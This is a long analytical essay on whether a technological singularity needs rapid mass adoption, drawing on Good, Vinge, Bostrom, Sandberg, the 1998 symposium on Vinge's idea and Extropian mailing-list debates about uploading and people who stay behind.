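# Does a technological singularity require rapid mass adoption?

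## What a singularity is, and what adopting one would mean

A technological singularity is a very rapid transformation of civilisation caused by greater-than-human intelligence. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1990s, some of the people who took it most seriously also hoped to alter their own brains and bodies, which raised a question earlier writers had not needed to ask: how many people would have to change themselves for a singularity to happen? One answer is that most people would have to, and soon. On this view, if a small minority changed first and everyone else followed over decades, the transition would be too slow to be a singularity. Judging that answer requires defining some terms, because "singularity" has several meanings and people can adopt very different things on the way to one.

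### The feedback argument

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

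Later writers often equate the singularity with the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses both terms for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

Good's steps establish a direction but not a speed. Each machine can improve on the last, but the improvements might take an hour or a decade, and they might get harder as the easy ones run out. A simple equation in Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, shows how much depends on this. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that it grows at the rate

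X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential: fast, perhaps, but always finite. If φ is greater than 1, X goes to infinity at a definite date. Take a starting stock of 1 and set g at 5 per cent a year. With φ = 1 the stock reaches about 2.7 after twenty years. With φ = 2 it doubles in ten years, stands at 20 after nineteen, and has no finite value at twenty. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Sandberg's view is that such a model can still fit current or near-future growth well, although it must stop applying somewhere before the fatal date. For Good's loop to deserve the word "explosion", then, φ has to exceed 1, or else g has to be very large. The 1965 argument assumes something of this kind without arguing for it.

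The modern use of the word "singularity" owes most to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge adopted Good's loop and added a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals over generations, while people can simulate the tests in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he speculated that the "Posthuman era" might be under way a month or two later, or even a day or two. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought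 that technical progress without it would produce only a glut of riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge paid special attention to the network and interface routes, which he called Intelligence Amplification and contrasted with artificial intelligence. He thought amplification was very likely easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people. It was also under way, largely unnoticed. For example, he wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top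 score on any written intelligence test.

### Three claims under one word

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and the introductory site AISafety.info notes that AI alignment researchers now make little use of the term, which people have applied inconsistently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a division in 1998 that clears up most of the confusion. It appeared in an online symposium on Vinge's idea, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom separated three claims: that change at some point becomes extremely fast (verticality), that minds well beyond the human level will come to exist (superintelligence), and that people before the event can't foresee what comes after it (unpredictability).

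One of these can be true without the others, and the number of adopters matters very differently to each. One superhuman mind in one laboratory is enough to make Superintelligence true. Unpredictability doesn't require many adopters either, because forecasts fail if even a handful of minds can act on the world in ways that nobody else understands. For Verticality, the number needed depends on what is supposed to change so fast. If it is the state of the art in some laboratory, a few people or machines may suffice. If it is civilisation, meaning how most people live, work and govern themselves, then the speed at which a new thing reaches most people matters a great deal. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical article, defines a singularity hypothesis as one that picks out a quantity, claims that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth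 will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The view that a singularity needs mass adoption is best understood as a doubt about the last step, since the quantity might grow rapidly among a few people and leave human history, for the time being, much as it was.

Sandberg draws a related distinction between a local singularity, in which a single entity or small group rapidly becomes more capable, and a global one, in which the whole economy evolves. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a singularity requires mass adoption, because one means the local kind and the other means the global kind.

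Vinge was less committed to Verticality than his admirers were. In his 1998 replies, he called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He inferred it mostly by analogy with past progress, and he denied that his singularity implied anything infinite. The argument nonetheless came to focus on speed. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he treated the timing claims as the central remaining issue.

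Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguishes soft and hard takeoffs by the speed of the transition. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. He has no term for a transition of intermediate length, such as six months. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, but hoped for a soft one, which he considered much safer. Later usage applies the terms more to machines. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one in which a general artificial intelligence improves itself over years or decades, though it still lists brain emulation and biological enhancement among the methods that might produce one.

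Vinge's soft takeoff is a way of passing through a singularity. A writer who shows that gradual adoption would stretch the change over ten years has therefore shown only that the takeoff would be soft, not that there would be no singularity. To reach the stronger conclusion, the writer has to make speed part of the definition, as the phrase "very rapid transformation" does, and then say how slow is too slow. A forty-year transition would be hard to classify, because it would be much faster than the spread of farming but much slower than anything Vinge described in 1993.

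### Self-transformation

People would adopt particular changes rather than a singularity itself, and the changes that matter most to this debate are the ones the Extropians discussed. The Extropians were a 1990s movement within transhumanism, the philosophy of moving from the present human condition to a "posthuman" one. They took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists Self-Transformation as one of the movement's five principles, along with Boundless Expansion, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. The posthumans the movement looked forward to might have any combination of enhanced physical, emotional, mental, intellectual or spiritual abilities, and it considered more enhancements better. The movement was also libertarian and held that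 people should choose for themselves, so any mass change would have to come from a very large number of separate decisions.

In this argument, self-transformation means radical, deliberate change to one's own mind or body. Getting new glasses or a university degree doesn't count.

An implant is the easiest case to picture. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. Few people would call that radical, because it restores a lost ability. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, and a link on that scale could add to what a healthy person can do. But Vinge thought that adding a high-bandwidth channel to the brain's existing ones was a vastly harder problem, and he suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while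 the embryo's brain was forming. If that is right, no adult alive when the most powerful implants were invented could use them, even if they wanted to.

A genetic change could be a treatment that alters the DNA in an adult's brain cells and gives her a far better memory. Making the same change in an embryo would differ because the parents would decide, their child would change, and some twenty years would pass before the child grew up and used the improved memory at work.

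Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Krieger and colleagues start from the premise that memory, belief and self-awareness all lie in the connections between neurons. A computer model that reproduced those connections, and could modify itself as a brain does when it learns, should therefore have the original's personality and identity. They describe two procedures. The first builds the model from a sufficiently detailed study of the brain. The second gradually replaces the neurons with tiny computers, so that there is no break in consciousness and no duplicate. The Extropians used "uploading" for this second procedure. An uploaded mind might run at hundreds to thousands of times the speed of a biological one, and at a thousand times the speed it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

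These speeds were projections based on hardware that did not exist. Speed alone may also matter less than it seems to. Vinge called a human-level mind that ran faster only "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

### Uptake and diffusion

Uptake is the share of a population that has adopted one of these changes at a given time. Diffusion is the process by which that share rises. Arguments about a singularity can go wrong by confusing the two. Two countries may both have an uptake of 5 per cent, but one may be on the way to 90 per cent within a decade while the other never rises above 5 per cent, because only 5 per cent of its people want the change.

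Adoption usually follows an S-curve. At first the curve is almost flat, because the product is expensive or unreliable and only enthusiasts, the rich and people with a special need take it up. It steepens as prices fall and people learn from earlier adopters, while there are still plenty of people left to persuade. Once most of those who want the product have it, the curve levels off, sometimes at a ceiling well below the whole population. This might take three years or seventy, so knowing that adoption follows an S-curve isn't enough to predict whether it will be fast.

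The same literature describes another S-curve that is easy to confuse with the diffusion curve. Krieger and colleagues expect technological progress to speed up and then slow down as it nears physical limits, and they define the Singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, which happens only once. Their curve tracks what a civilisation can do, while the diffusion curve tracks how many of its members have adopted a particular thing, and the two need not rise together.

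### Who has to adopt anything?

In these terms, Vinge's four routes are much less alike than they appear in his list. On the biological route, adopters undergo the change themselves, and their own minds become superhuman. The interface route is similar, except that the change may start with equipment that people can put down. On both routes, the number of superhuman minds at any date depends on uptake, so a slow S-curve means few of them for a long time. Vinge himself worried that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Even in his most hopeful sketch of the future, some people, whom he calls "stay-behinds", remain unaltered.

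The network route requires a great many people to be online, using ordinary devices, and no one has to alter their brain. Mass adoption is close to a precondition for this route, but most people would not think of going online as transforming themselves.

The machine route does not require the public to do anything. Good's argument involves only the people who build the first machine. The Extropians' own dating of the Singularity also followed this route. Krieger and colleagues reckoned that the cost of hiring one engineer in 1998 would buy about a hundred personal computers with a combined 50,000th of a human brain's raw power. Computers were doubling in power for their price every two years or so, which would close the gap in about 32 years, and the total brainpower of people and computers together would then begin to jump. The calculation depends on somebody buying the machines, but it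 does not require anyone to have an implant, an altered gene or an uploaded mind, even though the document was written by and for people who had made self-transformation a principle.

So the claim that a singularity requires rapid mass adoption must be assessed separately for each of the four routes. Anyone who makes it has to say which route they mean and what, if anything, ordinary people would have to adopt along the way.

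## The argument that a singularity needs mass uptake

In 1998, two contributors to an online symposium on Vinge's idea, edited by Hanson, came close to claiming that a singularity needs mass uptake. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, predicted that most of humanity would stay out of any singularity and that those who entered one would still depend on the rest. Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, argued that a few superhuman minds would speed the world up only gradually. Together, their comments contain most of the argument.

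### The symposium

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one idea critically, so he asked people to comment on Vinge's version alone. He invited 34 people, and 13 sent comments. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were among those who did not. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anybody could join a discussion on the Extropians' email list.

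The plan only partly worked. Fifteen posts from the list survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), and in one of them Hanson stops trying to establish exactly what Vinge meant. He concludes that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were separate from the concept. If that is right, Benford and More were arguing against Vinge's forecasts more than against his idea.

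Vinge ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computer systems. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage very complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which people and their machines together develop into a superhuman whole, probably very gently. He agreed that amplification might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened. He therefore considered the routes in which people change themselves, where uptake matters most, less likely than a hard takeoff from computer systems.

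### Benford's resistive term

In a short comment, Benford wrote that most of humanity won't take part, because a "simple resistive term" is enough to stop any singularity from being singular, and the real world always has one. The phrase comes from physics, where friction or electrical resistance often keeps a quantity finite where a simpler equation would have it go to infinity. He meant that nothing in human affairs works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that was pulling away from everyone else.

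He then supposed that a small group got away anyway. Its members would still have physical needs, and would have to protect themselves against people who resented them, because envy never goes away. The laws of physics would still bind them, so they could not explore the galaxy faster than light. Above all, they could command physical power only by dealing with the people they had left behind. Most people would barely be aware of them.

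Parts of Benford's comment are hard to reconcile, because people who barely know that a group has left are unlikely to be outraged by it. Benford may have meant that people would know who had left, and resent it, but not know what the group was now thinking about. On that reading, the comment is consistent, and its point is that the few can get ahead of everyone else in thought but still have to wait in the physical world.

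Vinge objected to very little of the argument. He was curious what form the resistive term would take and accepted that there might be unforeseen problems, though he suspected that some supposedly immovable barriers were misconceptions. He stated only one disagreement, which was about physical power. He found it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend especially on the "stay-behinds".

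Vinge therefore did not dispute the prediction about participation. He did not need to, because he expected a few participants to be enough. He and Benford disagree about whether a small group that thinks far better than everyone else can also feed, power, supply and defend itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen and the keenest advocate of a singularity among them, answered Benford's view with a joke. In a mock-biblical post that Finney and colleagues include, each profession sees the singularity in its own image. Science-fiction writers have watched garbage crowd their books off the shelves and poor funding ruin the space programme, so they conclude that only a few will enter and that others will impede them. Yudkowsky includes himself, as an engineer of minds who exalts intelligence because he loves it. The joke offers a motive for holding Benford's view but no reason to think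 it false.

### What resistance does to a runaway

Benford's point about resistive terms is a mathematical one, so it can be checked. Take the growth equation from Sandberg's overview with an exponent of 2, and choose units so that the constant is 1:

dx/dt = x²

Here x is whatever is running away, such as the capability of the leading group. If x = 1 at the start, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Now add resistance that grows faster than the drive:

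dx/dt = x² − 0.01x³

At the start the resistance cancels only 1 per cent of the drive. When x is 10 it cancels 10 per cent, and when x is 50 it cancels half. At 100 the two balance, so x levels off there and never becomes infinite. The time needed to reach any level below 100 is

t = 1 − 1/x + 0.01 ln(99x / (100 − x))

and it compares with the unresisted case as follows.

| Level of x | Time without resistance | Time with resistance |
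|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 1.026 |
| 90 | 0.989 | 1.057 |
| Infinite | 1.000 | Never |

Benford is right that the singularity in the mathematician's sense has gone, but most of the speed remains. The resisted curve reaches 50 at about t = 1.03, less than 5 per cent later than the unresisted one. If one unit of time is 33 years, x starts by growing at about 3 per cent a year. With resistance, growth peaks at about 75 per cent a year, and x climbs from 10 to 50 in a little over three years. The eventual flattening at 100 would matter very little to people living through those years.

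Stronger resistance limits growth more. If the coefficient is 0.25 instead of 0.01, x levels off at 4, and its percentage growth rate never rises more than a third above its starting value. That would not count as a singularity. The ceiling is always one divided by the coefficient, so whether resistance prevents a singularity depends on the size of the coefficient, which Benford did not estimate.

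Not every kind of resistance keeps x finite. A drag of 0.5x halves the growth rate at the start, but because it grows more slowly than the drive, x still becomes infinite at about t = 1.39. Glitches and power cuts keep x bounded only if they get worse faster than the group gets better at dealing with them. Friction can also slow everything down in proportion. With dx/dt = 0.1x², the runaway takes ten times as long, but x still becomes infinite. Showing that the transition would be slow requires this kind of friction or a very low ceiling, and showing that x stays finite is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

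Growth can stay finite without being slow, so singularity claims need not involve a growth curve that turns vertical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity at a definite date. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* says that even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion.

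These equations also count against Benford's "because", since they have no variable for how many people take part. Resistance may limit how far a group gets, but it is not evidence that the group will be small. That prediction has to rest on what people want and can afford, which Benford's comment addresses only in the remark about envy.

### More's Surge

In his comment, More had no doubt that human-level AI, or some networked equivalent, would arrive eventually. But he questioned two things Vinge seemed to assume: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that the world would then change completely within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

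On the first, More granted that an AI with human abilities could soon run faster. But a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and a limited grasp of long chains of reasoning. It would also need the cooperation of slower minds and have to wait for the results of experiments. This waiting limits the gain from faster thinking. If a project takes nine months of thought and one month of waiting, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes in just over a month. That is roughly a tenfold gain, and thinking even faster would add little.

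He added that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and that cognitive scientists have not yet used it to raise themselves to a higher level. People can also match some of a fast machine's advantage by dividing the work among many researchers. So he expected large improvements in intelligence to take years or decades, possibly centuries. *Singularity Analysis*, a longer response to the symposium, addresses this doubt by examining one design for a self-improving AI.

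The second doubt concerns uptake and does not depend on the first. More thought that even if a mind far beyond the human level appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. To change anything, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to fit into an economy dominated by slower organisations and work mostly at their pace. As it did so, it would speed up other processes and, slightly, the whole economy. More doubted that he could change the world single-handedly even if he were a superintelligence.

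More concluded from this that the pace of change depends on how many superintelligences are at work and how far they outperform everyone else. He thought one or a few would not speed up economic and technical development much. He called what he expected a "Surge, not a Singularity".

His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but their productivity had visibly improved only in the few years before 1998, once firms had rebuilt their procedures around the machines. In this case, the gains from a powerful technology did depend on organisations changing first. But it is only one case, and it may not apply to a superintelligence, which might be good at redesigning companies, something a mainframe in 1975 could not do.

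An exchange on the email list gives More some support. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. The result would be "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limit on growth. If so, even a great many more new ideas might do little to speed up change in ordinary life.

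In the posts that Finney and colleagues collect, Hanson also pointed out that growth had risen greatly over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of the human brain. Computers had become enormously faster over the last century, and growth had barely responded. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. That was reasonable in 1998, and it means that Hanson's point about computers is weak evidence about a world in which machines or altered people do most of the thinking.

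More's rule has a weakness as an argument for mass uptake. It has two factors, the number of minds and the size of their lead, and a large lead might make up for small numbers. A hundred minds with an immense lead could matter as much as a million with a modest one. To show that large numbers are indispensable, More needs a reason why a bigger lead stops helping at some point. His reason is that any superintelligence must work through people and firms, which are slow. He recognised one exception, which is close to Vinge's answer to Benford. If advanced robotics and nanotechnology (manufacture by placing individual molecules) came first, physical change need not take so long.

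In More's view, mass uptake would also not be enough to produce a singularity. He thought that even millions of very fast minds, working together on science and organisation, would produce swift improvement but no radical break. He considered closer integration of people and machines the most likely route to superintelligence, and he thought this kind could spread quickly. The world would then change faster, but he did not consider "more rapid" change a singularity.

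### The same forecast under a different name

Four years later More was willing to call the Surge a singularity. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More offers three definitions. One is a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Another is runaway superintelligent AI that leaves humans behind. The third, "Singularity as Surge", is a historically brief transition from the human condition to a posthuman one, in which the pace of change need not approach infinity.

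The Surge version is unusual in allowing for uneven uptake. People may be at different stages at the same time, and may become posthuman in steps. In More's view, for instance, people were fairly likely to achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He expected the Surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess of around mid-century. His forecast had changed much less than his terminology, but the new version allowed a transition spread over decades, with some people ahead of others, to count as a singularity.

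He still maintained that practice tends to lag behind technology and that projections rarely allow for this delay. He thought the same neglect explained many failures of the dot-com years, when companies' business models required major changes in consumer behaviour.

Kurzweil replied that resistance hardly slows progress. He argued that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. This does not fully answer More, because Kurzweil's trends mostly measure what technology can do, such as how much computing a given sum will buy. Those trends may continue through a war while the public still takes decades to use the technology they make possible.

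In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More (2024) describes the singularity as "really several concepts". In June 2025 he began a series in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", and in August followed it with "The Non-Singular Singularity". The first instalment restates the 1998 case and adds to its list of brakes. Electrification and the personal computer took a long time to fit into existing businesses. Customer-management software works only if salespeople trust one another enough to share leads. Regulations differ between countries, and many people distrust new technology.

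In the second instalment, More asks whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding both an intelligence explosion and a future nobody can foresee. A reader objected that change may not be accelerating, since productivity in the United States grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. More himself apparently replied, conceding that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential and that AI had so far shown no sign of raising economic growth, but adding that many enthusiasts expect a phase change that past growth figures could not reveal in advance. That is fair, but if past trends reveal little about such a break, the slow spread of electricity and computers is also weaker evidence about it.

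### Four premises

Nobody in 1998 set out the argument as a sequence of steps. Put together from Benford and More, with one addition, it has four premises:

1. A singularity is a very rapid change of civilisation as a whole.
2. At first, only a small minority would transform themselves.
3. The rest would follow over decades, if at all.
4. The minority could not transform the world alone.

The addition is "over decades". Benford said that most people would not take part, and gave no timetable.

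The argument for mass uptake has two premises. A singularity is by definition a rapid change in civilisation as a whole, and a small minority can't bring one about alone. Other people must therefore join in quickly. This shows only that more than a small minority must join, and a fifth of the population might be enough. The conclusion that most people must join also requires assuming that civilisation changes roughly in proportion to the share of people who have changed themselves.

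The slow-transition claim depends on all four premises. A few people transform themselves, they cannot remake the world alone, and everyone else takes decades to follow, so civilisation takes decades to change. Another unstated assumption is that this is too slow for a singularity. Bostrom, in the same symposium, thought that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a singularity, since several years would presumably pass before it was used to make most things. Decades are far too slow by his standard, but they may be acceptable by the one More adopted in 2002.

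The participants accepted very different parts of this argument. Vinge began his 1993 essay by comparing the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth, which fits the first premise well. He did not dispute Benford's prediction of a minority, but he denied that the minority would be helpless. In More's view, a few superintelligences would be nearly helpless at first, but he rejected the slow spread, at least on the route he thought most likely. Benford came nearest to accepting the whole argument, but even he did not say that gradual adoption would produce a gradual transition. Extropians had argued that same year about how many people would upload, and Sandberg asked in his contribution to the symposium whether groups with better technology would keep pulling further ahead. Those discussions are the places to look for evidence on the middle and last premises.

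### True by definition, or true of the world

The claim that a singularity needs mass uptake could mean that most people must use what the new technology produces, or that most people must alter their own minds or bodies. If a thousand uploaded people redesigned medicine, farming and the energy supply, nearly everyone on Earth might be living on the results within two years, even though nobody else had altered their own mind or body. That would be mass uptake in the first sense but not the second.

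Someone might say that this is not a singularity because most people have not been uploaded. That makes mass uptake part of the definition of a singularity, so the claim is true by definition. But it gives no reason to expect a slow or gentle future, since the thousand uploads have still overturned everyone's way of life.

The causal version is more interesting. It implies that the story could not happen, because a thousand uploads, however brilliant, could not get their medicines tested, their power stations built or their crops planted in two years without help from people who are slower, less well informed and perhaps hostile. This is an empirical claim and might be false. Benford's remark about physical power supports this version, as do More's remarks about money and organisations.

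The frictions More describes don't fully support the mass-uptake claim, because they all concern the uptake of new products rather than self-transformation. Firms have to reorganise, customers have to change their habits, and regulators have to approve things, but nobody has to get an implant or upload. Electricity completely changed most people's lives without changing their bodies. If the products of a transformed minority can spread much faster than the transformation itself, civilisation could change quickly while nearly everyone stayed biologically the same.

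Vinge expected something like this for equipment. Replying to Sandberg, he predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. In an interview from about 1997, which More quotes, Vinge also said that such advances give "immediate and enormous advantages" to the groups that make them, and that people who abstain will lose. He gave no evidence for either forecast, and the second doesn't quite show that abstainers would change their minds, since people sometimes refuse things that would help them compete, especially if they involve brain surgery. But such competition could push untransformed people to use the minority's tools long before it pushed them to join the minority.

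A defender of the full claim would have to show that the products are useless to people who have not changed themselves, or that such people could not adapt to them quickly. The first might be true of a device that only an enhanced brain could operate, but it is much less plausible for a cheap vaccine or a better battery. The second is More's argument again, and its strength depends on whether a few very capable minds would have to wait for existing firms or could build new ones instead.

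## Whether a change confined to a few counts as a singularity

The first premise of the argument is that a singularity changes civilisation as a whole. If so, a few people could leave everyone else far behind without causing a singularity. The Extropians discussed this possibility on their email list in October 2000. They thought it could easily happen and mostly debated what the people who went ahead would owe to the rest.

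### The "Incomplete Singularity" thread

The discussion began after someone on the list urged Adrian Tymes to press his relatives to sign up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Tymes (2000) explained in *Incomplete Singularity* that he meant to sign up himself, but his relatives would not, and pressing them would only damage his relationships with them. He thought they refused because wanting to live for ever, or expecting to die, is often part of who a person is. Members of the list could picture themselves enjoying life at a thousand years old, or a billion, while many other people picture themselves at seventy or eighty, having done everything they wanted to do. Tymes thought there were no small steps from one outlook to the other, so urging someone to make the change amounts to asking them to reject their own sense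 of self.

He then applied this to the singularity, suggesting that perhaps only people who wanted it could take advantage of it, and that only a small fraction of humanity might be comfortable changing so fast. The most able people would join out of self-interest and leave the rest "ignorant, confused, and mostly stagnant". Some of those ahead might exploit those behind, while others tried to help people who did not want help. He also thought history showed that ordinary people act against an elite that becomes too powerful.

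Tymes thought that latecomers would not catch up. The Industrial Revolution was a finite series of changes, so people could adopt it gradually, but he expected the singularity to be "an eternal state of flux", in which people either keep upgrading or stay where they are and watch the others go beyond comprehension. Suppose one woman improves her abilities by 10 per cent a year, and her neighbour starts doing the same twenty years later, when she is 6.7 times as capable as he is. If her improvements run out at that point, he draws level after another twenty years, but if they never run out, she stays 6.7 times as capable for ever. Both people adopt the change either way, so complete uptake doesn't guarantee that everyone ends up equally capable.

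Samantha Atkins, in *Re: Incomplete Singularity* (2000), doubted that the choice was so stark. She thought people grew tired of being stuck with the same limited self rather than tired of life. For her, the way forward was to take one step after another towards goals a person cares about, and an immortal might happily spend an eon at one level before moving to the next. If so, there may be no clear line between people who have passed through a singularity and people who have not, and anyone counting the participants would have to draw one arbitrarily.

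Atkins was less willing than Tymes to leave refusers to their choice. She argued that immortals shouldn't let other people die of a mistake, just as adults don't let children kill themselves by accident. She saw three possible courses: overrule the refusers for their own good, leave them the Earth or somewhere like it, or put them in a virtual world where they could live out their choices, including "death", until they decided otherwise. The second would leave the refusers' lives much as they were, but the other two would change everyone's circumstances, including theirs. She thought exploitation unlikely, because immortals would have little use for unenhanced labour. She also wanted to end severe poverty before the singularity and guarantee everyone's basic needs, which she thought would remove most of the danger of an uprising.

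Sandberg (2000), replying under the same title, called the prospect of some people going on while the rest remained one of the main "Scary Arguments Against the Singularity", since exponential growth might mean that differences grow exponentially too. It was one of the objections that seemed to work best when he lectured first-year students on loosely transhumanist subjects. He saw the same problem in any knowledge economy where people can rise by effort. Some wrongly think they can't rise, some find it too hard, and some are content where they are. He thought redistributing money or rights would not help them, but a more optimistic social climate might spread ambition.

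Even so, Sandberg considered it "completely OK" to decline. He understood transhumanism as having no single scale of progress, and he thought people who stayed behind for the sake of their own values would add to humanity's diversity. His condition was that they decide rationally and with good information, so ethical posthumans would want to give them an unbiased picture of what they were missing.

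In his reply, Tymes doubted that anyone could meet this condition. At the e-commerce firm where he worked, he had taught some non-technical colleagues to write small programs that saved them time. Others saw the results but refused to learn. He asked how people who stay behind could have accurate information about a way forward they can't comprehend, and how anyone could show that incomprehension wasn't their real reason for staying. Sandberg answered that ignorance has many levels, from mistaken facts to values that determine which information a person will accept, and that the line between education and coercion is hard to draw. This doesn't fully answer Tymes's objection, but the objection applies equally to people who say yes, because someone about to upload for the first time doesn't comprehend the result either.

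People can also have good reasons to refuse without understanding posthuman life. A contributor who signed as Spudboy100 (2000) imagined an uploaded Sandberg who had lost his humor and enthusiasm, and whom a court eventually declared dead. The story's moral was that the technology should be flawless before people try it.

None of these contributors suggested that the event would not count as a singularity if most people stayed out. The thread's title also implies that a singularity can happen without being complete. They thought wide participation might make a singularity fairer or safer, and that its absence was a reason to worry about one.

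### Social shear

Two years earlier, in a post to the Extropians email list (1998), Finney had described a similar split, which he called "social shear". The term comes from mechanics, where shear strain is the distortion of a material whose layers slide past one another. Finney added that such strain "often resolves itself catastrophically". He attributed the split to the large stock of existing technology and people's natural conservatism, and he suspected that economic growth might stop being the best measure of progress.

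That remark bears on the slow-transition claim because rock along a fault can stay still for a century and then move several metres in under a minute. If societies behaved this way, slow uptake would not ensure a slow transition, because strain could build for decades while most people's lives seemed normal. But Finney didn't say what would break, or why suddenly. Some faults creep harmlessly, and nothing in the metaphor shows which kind a society resembles.

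Hanson replies that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice. This is a good answer if the question is how fast the world as a whole changes, but a weaker one to the worry about a gap opening between people. Unlike an unused design for a better engine, a design for a better brain separates people once some use it and others refuse. A faster supply of such designs would widen the gap even if average growth hardly changed.

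In the same reply, Hanson granted for the sake of argument that computers might dominate the economy and keep growing at their existing rate. The economy might then double about every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That is growth of about 41 per cent a year, which would multiply output about a thousand times over twenty years. Anyone who requires faster growth than that will reject nearly every scenario, however many people take part.

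Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the Extropians email list, thought that a singularity might not show up in growth figures. If human beings dissolved into a common pool of thinking abilities, science-fiction writers might be unable to imagine what came next, while an economist saw only "a modest increase in GNP". Sullivan argued that firms and markets already do superhuman work; he had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Linking brains together would therefore revolutionise individual lives but change organisations much less. In terms of superhuman accomplishments, he thought the singularity had already happened or was under way, but only in part of the world, because the kind of organisation he credited for it was spreading slowly beyond the countries he called the West.

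### Horizon or singularity?

Sullivan could say that the singularity had already happened because he judged it by what organisations can do. Michael Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, judged it by what an observer can foresee and concluded that it never happens. He thought of a singularity as the horizon of a person's view of the future, which moves ahead as people approach it because they become more intelligent and see further. Observers at every stage, he argued, call themselves human and regard people far behind them as savages and anyone far ahead as superhuman. He expected every nation to contain groups that could not understand one another, divided by the versions of the software they ran rather than by their ages.

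Lorrey was sure that some people already found internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible. On the Extropians email list, the writer Damien Broderick joked that this must be why those people used awestruck terms like "geek" and "nerd". The joke has some force, since people who can't follow what a group is doing can still know enough about it to form an opinion. Finney had similarly argued that a butterfly has no idea what people are thinking but deals with them fairly successfully by avoiding large animals. Someone on the near side of Lorrey's horizon might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that mattered most to that person.

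Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He also liked that "horizon" suggests ongoing change. But he preferred "singularity" for two main reasons, which he sent to the Extropians email list. First, human minds have been flexible enough to cope with past technological horizons, but he expected this change to be larger, more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. Second, a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person. One could describe a child as an enhanced four-cell embryo, but Vinge thought the change too great for that description to fit. He also thought that if parts of a distributed computer system became as capable as people, it would be hard to say which self had persisted.

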